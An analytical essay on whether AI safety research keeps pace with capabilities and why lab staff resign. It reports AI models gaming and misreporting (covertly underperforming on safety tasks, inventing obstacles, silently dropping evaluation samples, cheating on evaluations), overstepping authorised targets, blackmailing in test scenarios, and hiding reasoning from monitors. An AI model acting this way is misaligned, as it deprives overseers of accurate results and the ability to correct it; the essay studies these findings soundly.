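These numbers probably overstate how much AI can do in ordinary work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, which lets developers train models heavily. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far weaker performance on real tasks. He is right about the level of performance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October agents completed 46% of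 research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so the research tasks they could complete half the time were ones that would take a person a few hours at most. But that share had doubled from 23% in March. OpenAI cautioned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

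METR also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, looking at internal test scores and interviewing staff, to find out how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. METR's best guess, as Mowshowitz summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, sees at least some chance that the speed-up partly reflects Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, which would make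 that part a one-off.

Nobody has a measure of safety comparable to METR's time horizon. Safety tests measure how often a model does a particular bad thing, such as blackmailing an engineer or cheating on a task. These rates can't be combined into an overall measure of safety, and a test becomes much less informative once a developer trains a model on it. One possible measure is the length of the longest task on which people and their monitoring tools would reliably catch a model sabotaging the work. If that length doubled every eight months while the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would mostly settle whether safety work is falling behind.

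An AI model can misbehave less often than its predecessor and still be more dangerous if it is more capable. Suppose an assistant oversteps its instructions once in every 1,000 tasks, and the worst it can do is delete a folder that takes a day to restore. If it does that every time, people lose ten days of work over 10,000 tasks. Its much more skilled successor oversteps half as often, but one of those five times it breaks into another company's systems, which takes 200 days to clean up. If the other four each take a day to fix, the total is 204 days, about twenty times as much.

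### Progress on behaviour

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out two months earlier. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Astra is also the first model that OpenAI rates as critical for hacking, and OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

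Other comparisons of the two models give mixed results. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports both a related test by the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI's measurements of how well each model can control its written reasoning.

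| What the model did | Who tested it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went beyond its authorised target | OpenAI | 48% | 0% |
| Completed a simulated attack on outside software, beyond the scope of its task | UK AI Security Institute | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Changed its written reasoning when told to | OpenAI | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The top two rows look contradictory, since both tests measure whether a model stays inside its limits. One likely reason is that the institute counted completed attacks, and a more capable model completes more of the attacks it starts, so some of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may be skill rather than willingness. Astra also behaved much better when the institute told it that anything not on the list was out of bounds. OpenAI modelled its own test on an incident its staff had spent weeks studying, and Astra may have recognised the situation or learned to handle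 that kind of case in particular. Neither result is enough to rank the two models.

OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but left known obstacles out of its reports more often. Mowshowitz takes unchanged scores as a sign that safety is falling behind, because he expects later models to be better at recognising tests and to face harder situations. Two months is a short time for judging a trend, though.

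The best-documented progress on methods concerns the blackmail problem that Leike discussed in January. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic addressed it. The researchers used fictional scenarios in which a model could get its way by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

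Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI resists the temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, which lowered the rate to about 3%. Nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

The researchers got the same improvement with about 1/28 as much text by switching to examples in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The model trained on these also did better on a broad audit of other kinds of misbehaviour, which is the more interesting result because the examples looked nothing like the test. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time. In a separate experiment, the researchers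 trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. This cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in further tests such gains survived later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like those in a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate on the test fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the same test. An outsider who saw only the two scores would have thought the models equally safe.

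Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on smaller models, and say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Anthropic ran into this problem a few months later. Leike, Hubinger and Marks sound very different when they write alone, but as co-authors all three put their names to the statement that aligning superintelligent models "is still an unsolved problem".

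The evidence on cheating by AI models is mixed. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK institute put five leading models through 475 test runs each and caught all five cheating, for example by looking up answers online or getting around network restrictions. When testers asked about it afterwards, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. But the stronger models did not cheat more than the weaker ones, and the institute thinks a model's training matters more here than its ability, so developers can apparently reduce cheating. A low cheating rate on such a test may still make a model look better than it is, since OpenAI's own tests found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested.

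### What is getting harder

Finding training methods that worked against blackmail took a lot of experimenting. Anthropic has used them on every model since Opus 4.5, but Kutasov and colleagues write that fully aligning a frontier model will take other methods too, such as a way to keep the rewards in training consistent with Claude's constitution. They also admit that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic on its own.

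Oversight has gone backwards, roughly as Pachocki described. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let people oversee frontier models are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. In OpenAI's figures, the rate at which models altered their written reasoning when instructed to rose quickly, from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. In some successful simulated attacks, run at the highest reasoning settings, Astra wrote no reasoning at all.

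A monitor that reads reasoning is no use in such a case, though one that watches actions might still work. OpenAI points out that it mostly found these weaknesses by telling Astra to evade its monitors. A model that can hide something when told to may not do so unprompted, but a lab that relies on monitoring needs to know that its model can't. At the launch, Pachocki warned reporters that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Greg Bensinger, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, 2026).

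### Astra's weaker work on safety research

That August, OpenAI researchers noticed that Astra was oddly unhelpful on safety projects. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* dates the first reports to 20 August, two weeks before the launch. One researcher's project on model sabotage made no progress for days, then progressed quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

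To test the suspicion, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the work looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. Sol had shown essentially no gap.

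Open refusals explain little of the gap, which was still five points after the researchers excluded them. It shrank to 0.75 points only when they also removed every run in which Astra's written reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger.

Astra probably wasn't plotting against safety research. Much of that research looks harmful out of context. Testing monitors, for example, requires training a model to evade them, and a model heavily trained against harmful requests may be reluctant to help. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no sign of a strategy, though it can't rule out motives that never appear in the written reasoning. Roon, the pseudonymous OpenAI employee, thought the behaviour was misaligned but not malicious. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would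 tell the user it didn't want to help.

The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. In certain tests, at least one automated grader gave higher scores for quietly doing less than for openly refusing or doing the job. OpenAI could not show that this grader caused the gap to grow.

The study matters most for automated alignment research, which depends on AI agents doing this kind of work. A lab that knew about a 40% shortfall could roughly make up for it by putting 1,600 agents on a safety project instead of 1,000. But in most of these sessions OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment, and an error nobody notices ends up in the results. In one case Astra filtered out some of the samples in a safety evaluation without making this clear to the user. For example, a team might ask agents to test a new monitor on 100 simulated acts of sabotage,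 and the agents might quietly drop the 20 hardest, all of which the monitor would have missed. If it caught 76 of the remaining 80, the team would see a success rate of 95% and deploy a monitor whose true rate is 76%.

OpenAI caught the problem partly because it had another model that did the same work properly. If every model in a later generation had the habit, researchers might simply conclude that the safety problems were hard.

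There are also more ordinary signs that AI helps capabilities research more than safety research. Infobae reports that pretraining researchers working on GPT-6.2 Astra credited OpenAI's coding agent with some of the insights behind the model, while the researchers who monitor for safety credited people with every idea they named. METR asked models to design new evaluations, a large part of safety researchers' work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Both findings come from small groups, but they fit Pachocki's point that training improves easily measured skills first. Leike's team does get a lot of help from AI, mostly with code, which is comparatively easy to check.

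### Outside grades and the resources for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the best-known outside assessment of AI companies' safety. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded the previous winter, four got a lower grade this time and only Meta got a higher one.

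The companies scored lowest in the index's existential safety category, which covers a company's strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control, its internal monitoring, its technical safety research and its support for outside research. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and every other company an F. The reviewers called the companies' efforts in this area "entirely inadequate", and some objected that the main approaches only detect problems rather than prevent them. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

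Grades like these depend on who gives them. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a slowdown, and the panel included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, both of whom have warned about AI risk for years. A panel that shared Narayanan and Kapoor's views would presumably care less about existential safety strategies. The index also covered evidence only up to 3 June, before the summer's incidents and the pauses that followed. More importantly, it mostly judges conduct and preparation. When xAI fell from a D to an F, reviewers had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, but that doesn't show whether alignment methods are improving.

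The most direct evidence of effort would be how much staff time and computing power each company devotes to safety, but few figures are public. The most useful recent one comes from OpenAI, which reported that the weeks its researchers worked on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. New hires and transfers both contributed, and growth sped up after the Hugging Face incident. No other major research area at the company grew by as many weeks.

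That is a substantial increase, but it doesn't show what share of the total goes to safety. If safety went from 100 working weeks to 177 while another area went from 40 to 110, the other area would have grown more than twice as fast, but safety would have gained more weeks. The figure also counts only people's time. Infobae reports that by October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of AI agents per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, and those agents may have worked mostly on capabilities or mostly on safety. For computing power, the best-known figure is still the fifth that OpenAI promised its superalignment team and never delivered. Benton's claim that every company underinvests in safety may well be true, but nobody can check it with these numbers.

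### The measured part of the claim and the predicted part

Training methods improved a lot between early 2025 and late 2026, so the claim that safety work has stalled is wrong. In their developers' own tests, newer Claude models blackmail far less than Claude 4 did, and Astra drew fewer serious flags than Sol. No one can tell from the public record whether the methods improved as fast as capabilities, because the two have no common unit of measurement.

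The evidence for the pessimists' view is much stronger on oversight. Over three successive OpenAI models, the only measure of monitoring with comparable figures got sharply worse while the models became more capable. By that measure, oversight declined outright rather than just improving more slowly than capabilities. The Astra study suggests the same problem in a practical setting, because a new kind of misbehaviour had got past monitors that OpenAI considered central to its safety plans.

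The rest of the claim is about systems that nobody has built. One prediction is that today's training will stop working once models do things that people can't check. The evidence on generalisation makes this plausible. However, by May Kutasov and colleagues had seen no sign that their methods weaken as models grow, but they had little systematic evidence that the methods hold up.

If each model arrives sooner than the last, as 80,000 Hours explains, the company has less time to check each one before it starts helping to build the next. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says METR's work at Anthropic moved him strongly towards thinking that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately towards thinking that progress will then keep accelerating by itself. Experiments need computing power as well as researchers, and a shortage of it could still hold back a company with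 unlimited AI staff. In that case, safety researchers would have more time than the most pessimistic insiders expect.

Better scores on the existing tests won't show who is right, because models can recognise tests. Experiments in which the researchers know the flaw in advance, like the one on Hacker Opus, can show more. The companies could also have people repeat a sample of AI agents' safety research, and publish how often the results differ.

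## How often pessimism about safety is the reason people leave

Even if oversight of AI models is getting worse, people may be resigning for other reasons. In February and September 2026, news outlets described departing staff as a wave of people alarmed about safety. Some were, but others in the same articles had left over advertising or a military contract, and a few had given no reason.

### What the people who left said

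Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to LBC, he saw the danger as coming "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from many connected crises. Gizmodo found that he called this a "poly-crisis" in a footnote, citing a philosophy book about CosmoErotic Humanism. He criticised conduct at Anthropic only vaguely, writing that people there faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that he also felt he had achieved all he had hoped to at the company. He planned to take a degree in poetry. In these reports, he does not claim that alignment research is falling behind.

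Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), she had spent two years helping to shape its safety policies and how it built and priced its models. She resigned because OpenAI had begun putting advertisements in ChatGPT. She did not object to advertising itself, but she worried that a company selling advertisements would be tempted to exploit what people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs when they thought it had no ulterior motive.

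Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI in March over its agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal* quotes a post in which she wrote that the company had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined", which she called a governance concern. She thought surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. OpenAI later said she had run hardware and operations within its robotics division and was not a researcher, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026).

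Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several Google employees also publicly said they had quit over the company's own Pentagon deal in April. Alignment researcher Alex Turner is the best known of those who left over military work. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* reports that René Mayrhofer, a senior figure in Android security, objected to Google's military ties and its retreat from environmental commitments.

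The departures from xAI that February are harder to interpret. CNN's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (2026) reported that two co-founders quit within 24 hours of each other and at least five other staff announced their departures over about a week. CNN could not establish why the co-founders left. Elon Musk said he had reorganised the company to grow faster, which had "required parting ways with some people", so some of them may not have chosen to go.

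Robert O'Callahan's resignation from Google in September is a borderline case. He worked on tools for designing computer chips, and his team aimed to make AI much cheaper and faster to run. According to Financial Express, he thought AI was already "progressing too fast" and called the pursuit of superintelligence "inherently irresponsible". He could not find another Google project that wouldn't speed AI up. But he had also been considering the date for a while because of a backpacking trip with friends, and he wrote that his exit had "nothing to do with the recent spate of viral resignations".

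He denied that Coxon and the others had influenced him, which some readers could easily misread as a denial that AI worried him at all. He was clearly pessimistic about the size of the risk and the pace of AI, but he worked on chip tools and said little about how well alignment research was going.

| Main reason given in 2026 | Who left |
|---|---|
| The danger of AI, or safety work falling behind | Benton, Chughtai, Coxon, Engels, Robinson |
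| Partly the danger of AI | O'Callahan, Sharma |
| Another objection to the company | Hitzig (advertising); Kalinowski, Mayrhofer and Turner (military work) |
| No public reason, or a reorganisation | The xAI group |

Of the eleven people named in the table, five belong in the first row and two more come close. Press accounts tend to group people from different rows together. Financial Express lists Sharma and Kalinowski among those who left over "similar safety concerns" to Chughtai's. Kalinowski's concern was about safety in an ordinary sense, but an excellent alignment method would not have resolved it, since a perfectly obedient model could still carry out surveillance.

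The eleven people in the table all attracted news coverage, which makes them a poor sample of everyone who left. Journalists are more likely to write about someone who resigns with a warning about extinction than about an engineer who leaves for a shorter commute. The share of alarmed people is therefore almost certainly much higher in the table than among all leavers.

### Mixed motives and silence

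Most people have several reasons for leaving a job, and they tend to announce the one they are proudest of. Lilian Weng, who once led safety work at OpenAI, left the start-up Thinking Machines in summer 2026, saying that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused role. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that days later The Information reported she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. Both of her stated reasons may be true, but an outsider who knew only about her health would have guessed wrongly about her next job.

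People who leave without giving a reason may be pessimistic about safety, or they may be ambitious. Someone who fears a catastrophe may say nothing because she wants to stay on good terms with former colleagues or because a public warning might reduce the value of her shares. Such people never appear in a list of safety resignations. Researchers who leave safety work because they think it is going well, as Garriga-Alonso did, also attract little notice.

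Timing also makes it hard to tell why people leave. Employees at these companies receive much of their pay as equity that vests only after they have stayed for a set period. A pessimist may decide to leave in March but wait until September for equity to vest, and a journalist is then likely to connect the resignation to whatever happened in August.

### Whether resignation letters are cover letters

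The journalist Jacob Silverman suggested a less flattering explanation in the New York Times. According to Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing*, he argued that most departing safety researchers join competing labs, so their resignation letters are "de facto cover letters" for the next job. In this view, the researchers get credit for having principles while the industry carries on as before.

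Leike moved to Anthropic in 2024 after criticising OpenAI. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left the same year to concentrate more on safe AI, also went to Anthropic (Fortune, 2024), and has since moved to Thinking Machines. Moving between labs is also common among researchers generally. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the data firm Zeki's finding that, of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left Google DeepMind in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

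The argument fits the 2026 departures badly. Benton and Engels joined METR, Chughtai left to help others enter the field, Coxon left the industry, Sharma turned to poetry, and O'Callahan planned to study how AI agents debug code and to keep maintaining his own debugging tools. None of the six went to another frontier lab, and Engels had turned down offers from two. A dramatic resignation might still help someone get hired at a nonprofit, but nonprofits can't usually match the labs' pay.

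A move to a rival doesn't prove insincerity either. Leike had complained that his team at OpenAI couldn't get enough computing power. If he believed that Anthropic would supply it, going there was the obvious way to act on his complaint. Silverman's point is stronger as a criticism of the effect of such moves than of the motive, because a safety researcher who changes labs leaves the number of frontier labs unchanged.

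Another test of whether people left over safety is whether they gave up money to leave. Coxon is the clearest case, since he left before any of his Anthropic equity had vested. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios presumed that the Google researchers who resigned over safety left after their stock had vested, since they had worked there for years.

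People who leave after their first vesting date still usually give something up, because equity vests in stages. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic employees and others held stock options worth $98.2 billion on paper at the end of June, of which $50.1 billion had vested. Holders would generally lose their share of the remaining $48 billion or so by resigning. Resigning over safety mainly to impress future employers would therefore be expensive. Worried employees also have a large financial reason to stay and keep quiet, at least until more of their equity vests.

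Intelligibberish goes too far in the other direction by claiming that most of those who spoke out had sacrificed significant compensation. It gives no figures, and hardly anyone except Coxon has said how much they gave up.

### How many people leave anyway

A handful of resignations might be a large or tiny share of all departures. Nobody outside the labs has their exit records, but two firms have estimated staff turnover from public profiles.

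SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, calculated how many of the people each company had hired at least two years earlier stayed through their second year. The last column of the table converts this into a yearly rate, assuming people left at a steady pace.

| Company | Still there after two years | Implied departures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | About 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 12% |
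| OpenAI | 67% | About 18% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 20% |

The figures cover 2023 and 2024 and come from LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves and often update late. OpenAI's rate looks high next to Anthropic's but is close to Meta's, so it is fairly normal for a large technology company.

Zeki measured how many researchers and advanced engineers each company hires for every one who leaves. In 2025 the ratio was 22 to 1 at Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta. At Google DeepMind it fell from about 12 to 1 in spring 2023 to about 2 to 1 in summer 2026.

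These numbers allow a rough estimate for Anthropic. Its workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, a net gain of 4,360. If the company hired 22 people for each one who left, about 4,570 joined and 208 left. If people left at SignalFire's rate, nearer 500 did. At least three of them, Sharma, Benton and Coxon, resigned with public warnings, which is around 1% of the departures. Sharma's warning was only partly about AI.

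Differences between companies also count against the idea that pessimism drives many people out of the labs. Almost half of the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" at its launch worked at Anthropic, and its senior staff talk about extinction more openly than any other lab's. If fear of AI usually made people resign, Anthropic should be losing staff fastest, yet it keeps them best on both measures. Its fast-rising share value before the listing must explain some of this. But many worried people may also think Anthropic is where they can do most about the danger. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, so fear about AI may decide which lab people join more often than it makes them leave the industry.

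At Google DeepMind, where retention has worsened most, five current and former staff gave Nolan quite different explanations for the recent departures: rivals' pay, stock in companies about to list, low morale and frustration at where Google stood in the AI race. Somebody who leaves because Google is behind has nearly the opposite complaint to Benton's. The data firm's founder also linked the losses to tighter rules on publishing research, which had been one of the lab's main attractions for academics.

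### The safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024

The strongest evidence that safety staff left at an unusual rate comes from OpenAI in 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's count that about 30 people had worked on the safety of future AGI and only about 16 remained by late August, a loss of about 47%. Obsolete's *End of an Era* later put the loss at more than half, which is slightly too high.

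At OpenAI's usual departure rate of about 18% a year, roughly four of the 30 would have left in eight months, but more than three times that many did. With so small a group, some of the difference could be luck, but probably not all of it, so something was probably making safety researchers in particular leave.

Pessimism is a likely reason for the departures. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, and suspected that others shared his belief that the company was close to AGI and not ready for it. But he had left in April and could not speak for everyone's reasons. Leike's resignation may also have started others thinking about leaving, as happens when a popular manager goes, and Anthropic offered them similar work. Researchers who moved there to keep studying how to control AI may have lost faith in OpenAI but not in the research.

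Hiring also reduced safety researchers' share of OpenAI's staff more than the resignations did. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and 1,700 a year later. Thirty safety researchers would have been about 4% of the first number, and 16 are about 1% of the second. If none of the 30 had left, their share would still have fallen to under 2%. These figures ignore any safety researchers hired in the meantime.

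### What the signers' departures show

"Pacing the Frontier" offers another rough check, because its named signers are a known group who were worried enough about the pace of AI to say so. At launch on 28 July, 867 people had signed by name. By late September at least four of them (Coxon, Engels, Chughtai and O'Callahan), or about 0.5%, had left their jobs.

This count is a minimum, since it includes only people whose departures made the news. At the yearly departure rates for Anthropic and OpenAI, about 16 to 28 of the 867 would be expected to leave in two months for ordinary reasons alone. Signers may be unusually loyal, but more likely a dozen or more left without making the news. The count also excludes the 267 anonymous signers, and anyone planning to leave might have preferred to sign anonymously. Two months is also a short time to find a new job and give notice.

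The 0.5% is not the share of worried employees who resign, and the other 99.5% did not necessarily stay. The calculation can't show that concern about AI caused even the four departures, because there is no matching figure for colleagues who didn't sign.

An invented example shows why that comparison matters. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 300 of them pessimistic about safety. In a year, 15% of the pessimists leave (45 people), as do 10% of everyone else (70 people). An exit survey would find that 39% of the leavers were pessimists, and a newspaper might well report that they left over safety. But if the pessimists would otherwise have left at the same rate as their colleagues, 30 of the 45 would have gone anyway, and pessimism caused 15 of the 115 departures, or 13%.

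Nobody has published the numbers needed to do this calculation for the real labs. Pessimism about AI is plainly the reason a few named people left in 2026, because they explained it at length and some gave up money or better-paid offers to leave. It probably contributed to many of the departures from OpenAI's safety teams in 2024. There is no good evidence that it causes much of the turnover at the labs as a whole, where pay, new companies and frustration with management are enough to explain most of what outsiders can see. This could change. In February, Axios wrote in *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* that most people at these companies still believed they could steer the technology without great damage, though it cited no survey. By November, Mills's sources were describing a gloomier mood, but there are no turnover figures for that period yet.

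### Closing a safety team

News reports often count the closing of a safety team as part of the same exodus, even though the company makes that decision, not the employees. OpenAI has closed three such teams, each in different circumstances.

OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned. Some of the remaining members moved to other teams where, according to Kokotajlo, they could work on similar projects. In October 2024 the company disbanded its AGI Readiness team as the team's leader, Brundage, was leaving.

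The third closure, in February 2026, involved no reported resignations. OpenAI had set up its mission alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's goal of making AGI benefit everyone, not to research how to make models behave. According to Intelligibberish, OpenAI reassigned all seven members and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a mode allowing pornographic content in ChatGPT, did leave OpenAI, but the Wall Street Journal reported the same week that the company had fired her. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denied, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections.

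Intelligibberish suggests judging how seriously a company takes safety by how long its safety teams survive, but this measure would have been misleading for OpenAI in 2026. Between January and September, the mission alignment team ceased to exist, yet the time that OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77%. Closing a team can still do harm, because it scatters people who know which risks are urgent and may push some of them to leave later.

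## How much weight insider views deserve

Most of what outsiders hear about the pace of safety work comes from people like Coxon, Hubinger, and Mills's anonymous sources, and outsiders can check little of it. They can still ask what a speaker could have known, and whether the speaker would have said the same thing if the work were going well.

### What a lab job lets people know

Insiders see the newest models first. On 8 September OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar reward (Axios). Anyone who judged AI that week by the products on sale was judging an older system. Insiders also learn of failures earlier. Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) report in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI disclosed the July attack only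 after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

But even insiders miss things. Anthropic's staff took until August to find an incident from January. An estimate of the chance of extinction also depends partly on governments, which people learn little about by working at a lab. In the week Coxon resigned, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Coxon couldn't have learned from training models whether Bessent was right, let alone what will happen in 2050.

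In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepted Coxon's testimony about his colleagues and rejected his forecast. Marcus thinks the idea that AI will end humanity within five years is a fantasy. But he defended Coxon against false claims about his career, and he valued the resignation thread for showing what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking. Coxon was presumably well placed to describe that after about three years at the two companies. Marcus's own confidence that extinction won't come within five years is also a forecast, and he can't know the future any better than Coxon can.

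### Who takes these jobs, and who speaks up

People who worry about AI tend to seek out jobs in AI safety. Carlsmith, for example, had been writing about power-seeking AI for years before he joined Anthropic, so Anthropic's models can't be what first alarmed him. If most of a safety team arrived worried, a poll showing that 80% of the team is worried mostly reflects who was hired.

People who worry about AI are more likely to become safety researchers, just as people who worry about earthquakes are more likely to become seismologists. This selection effect doesn't make their views wrong, but it does make changes of mind more informative than fixed views. Greenblatt became more pessimistic during 2026 and Leike more optimistic during 2025, and the selection effect can't explain either change.

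Selection probably works against pessimists among the people who build the models. Someone who thinks the work will kill everyone is unlikely to apply, and the companies are unlikely to hire them. Alarm from a training researcher such as Coxon is therefore a bit more surprising than alarm from a safety researcher.

Insiders who speak publicly are a further selected group. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) looked at more than 70 cases of whistleblowing related to AI safety and published 22, six named and 16 anonymous. AIWI found that all six named cases were followed by some change at the company. But cases that changed something are easier to find out about, and a researcher who complained to her manager, got nowhere and left quietly would probably not be on the list. Four of the six also concern Facebook, Tesla, Microsoft's image generator or a Google search engine for China rather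 than the safety of frontier models.

The anonymous cases all date from the year ending in February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI, which could mean that those two companies behave worse or that reporters know more people there.

### What it costs to criticise a lab

The pressure to keep quiet was greatest at OpenAI before May 2024. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reports that, from 2017 or earlier, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and threatened to take back their vested equity, or make it unsellable, if they refused. Anyone who signed was liable without limit for later harm to OpenAI's finances or reputation. Futurism quotes the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement and reported that even admitting it existed would break it.

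Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though he stood to lose about $2 million in equity, 85% of his family's net worth. After Piper's story, OpenAI told former staff in a memo quoted in *OpenAI Fallout* that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel" any vested equity. It also promised to drop the clause from its standard paperwork and to release people who had already signed. So Kokotajlo's equity was safe, but he had no way of knowing that when he refused.

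The episode shows that outsiders can conclude little from silence. *OpenAI Exodus* records that when William Saunders left OpenAI's superalignment team in February 2024, he answered "no comment" when asked why. That September he told a Senate subcommittee that nobody knew how to make AGI safe, so his earlier silence had not meant he was content. AIWI cites an estimate that the agreements bound more than 500 people, of whom only five have publicly confirmed their release. Most of the others may be free to speak but have nothing they want to say.

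OpenAI's written rules have improved since then. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company replaced a three-page whistleblowing policy with a 13-page one that treats AI safety as a separate category of complaint and promises to acknowledge reports within two business days. AIWI judged that the new policy significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, but found no evidence that employees could enforce the promise of no retaliation in court. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published a whistleblowing policy. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. One company, which The Information didn't name, responded to AIWI's request to publish its policy with a cease-and-desist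 letter.

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Two days earlier, its president had signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators. Korbak had been a contact for one of the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that their letter left out part of what happened. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns.

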